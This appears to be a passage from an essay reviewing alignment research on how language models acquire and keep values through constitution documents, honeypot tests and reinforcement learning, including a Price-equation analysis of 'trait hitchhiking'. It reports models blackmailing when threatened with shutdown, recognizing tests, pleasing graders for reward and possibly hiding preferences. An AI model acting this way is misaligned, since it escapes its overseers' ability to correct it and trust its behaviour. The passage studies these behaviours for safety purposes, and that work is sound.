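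A model trained on a constitution could likewise learn to recite it without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different amounts and mixtures of constitution documents. Models that remembered more of the constitution also answered open-ended questions more in line with it and resorted to blackmail less often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that remembering the constitution caused the better behavior, because more training text could have improved both.

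The same models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The documents had apparently taught them facts about a character they did not fully identify with. The difference remained after training on good answers about values, and Kutasov and colleagues found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. It resembles the earlier finding that a network can encode a concept without using it, so a test of whether a model holds a value should have the model make a choice as well as answer a question.

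### When a model recognizes the test

A developer can easily write a burning house into a scenario for a language model, but the model may recognize that the scenario is invented. In examples that Højmark and colleagues collected, models told about a conflict between graders and users sometimes chose the users for the wrong reason, which a test that looked only at their choice would have missed. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that, and another because it treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

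Teaching the preferences through documents was meant to avoid this, since the coding task then mentions no conflict. Højmark and colleagues scanned their transcripts and found no clear case of a model suspecting that someone had planted its beliefs. They are unsure whether this will last, because a more capable model might notice the planted beliefs and suppress behavior that would reveal its preferences.

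Part of the improvement in Kutasov and colleagues' tests could also come from models recognizing the tests. After training on thousands of honeypots, a model might become better at spotting them and behave well there without changing elsewhere. The models could not have read the specific scenarios during their main training on text, because Anthropic published them afterward. The advice conversations did not look like the tests, so the improvement from training on them is harder to attribute to learning what a honeypot looks like. A model could still learn, more generally, to recognize conversations about ethics as occasions to behave well.

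Awareness of the grader may also weaken training. OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* teaches a model written rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues tested how well a version of this method prevents a model from secretly pursuing its own goals. Højmark and colleagues report that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If a model has learned only which situations reward honesty, another honest example may just teach it one more such situation.

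### What later training does to an unused value

After the training meant to teach values, language models often undergo reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics or programming, which may never involve those values. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how this later training can still change them. It uses the *Price equation*, which biologists developed to track how a trait becomes more or less common from one generation to the next.

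Let $s$ be 1 if a response shows a trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average $T$ is the share of responses with the trait. A training step makes each response $\omega$ times as likely as before. The change in $T$ is then

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s].$$

For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken hint in 20 percent of its responses, and a training step makes each of those responses 1.2 times as likely. The average of $\omega s$ is $0.2 \times 1.2 = 0.24$, so the covariance is 0.04 and the share of responses that agree with the hint rises to 24 percent. This can happen even if the reward does not directly depend on hints, as long as responses that follow the hint tend to score well for other reasons.

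Soubki and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Although rewards depended only on a response's quality, a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with hints from a user, rewarding only correct answers. To measure how much a hint influenced the model, they gave it each test question twice, with two different wrong hints, and compared how often it chose the first wrong answer with each hint. The equation closely matched the measured changes.

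In the simulation, a trait that no response showed could neither grow nor shrink. This would protect a value that never comes up in later training only if the model stored a separate set of probabilities for each prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on arithmetic can also change how it responds to a threat of being shut down. Suppose the model refuses to blackmail in 97 percent of such situations, and training on arithmetic happens to double the probability of the other responses. Refusals would fall to 94 percent, and nothing would correct the change because the arithmetic rewards neither favor nor oppose blackmail.

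The Price equation describes such a loss correctly if a researcher applies it to the shutdown prompts, but it doesn't predict the loss from the arithmetic rewards. To find $\omega$, the researcher has to run the model on the shutdown prompts before and after the training step. A developer who wants to know whether an unused value has survived therefore has to keep testing for it. Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring throughout training the traits that the reward does not target.

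When later training does exercise a value, its starting frequency matters. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, a behavior gains weight in each round of reinforcement learning in proportion to

$$\pi \times \bar{A},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behavior and $\bar{A}$ is how much better than average those attempts score. A behavior in one of 10,000 attempts therefore gains weight 1,000 times more slowly than one in a tenth of attempts, if both have the same advantage. The calculation resembles the earlier one for behavioral cloning, in which the benefit of learning a rare concept was $r \times D$. The developers found that combining the two quantities predicted how behaviors changed during reinforcement learning more accurately than starting frequency alone.

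This suggests that documents and invented scenarios could be useful before reinforcement learning begins. If they lead a model to sometimes show a behavior it almost never showed before, later rewards have something to reinforce. Kutasov and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. They gave further reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on constitution documents. The benefit of the documents lasted, and the documents and the later training worked well together. But the later training consisted of tasks that rewarded harmless behavior, so the result shows that values can survive training that exercises related ones. The experiment did not test how a long run of programming tasks would affect them.

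Such a run may favor a competing motive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that task variety could be one such pressure toward reward-seeking. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning can become dominant by the end of training even if it is very unlikely at the start. Trying to please the grader can help with every task, while honesty about failure helps only on tasks where the model can fail and the grader rewards admitting it.

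This only appears to conflict with another result from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that more varied training improved behavior. They took conversations in which users made harmful requests and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions. The tools were of no use for the requests, but the model improved faster on the honeypot tests than it did with the simple conversations. The variety in those environments gave the model more occasions to use the value that the developers wanted to teach. A wider range of programming tasks would offer few such occasions, but just as many chances to learn what graders reward.
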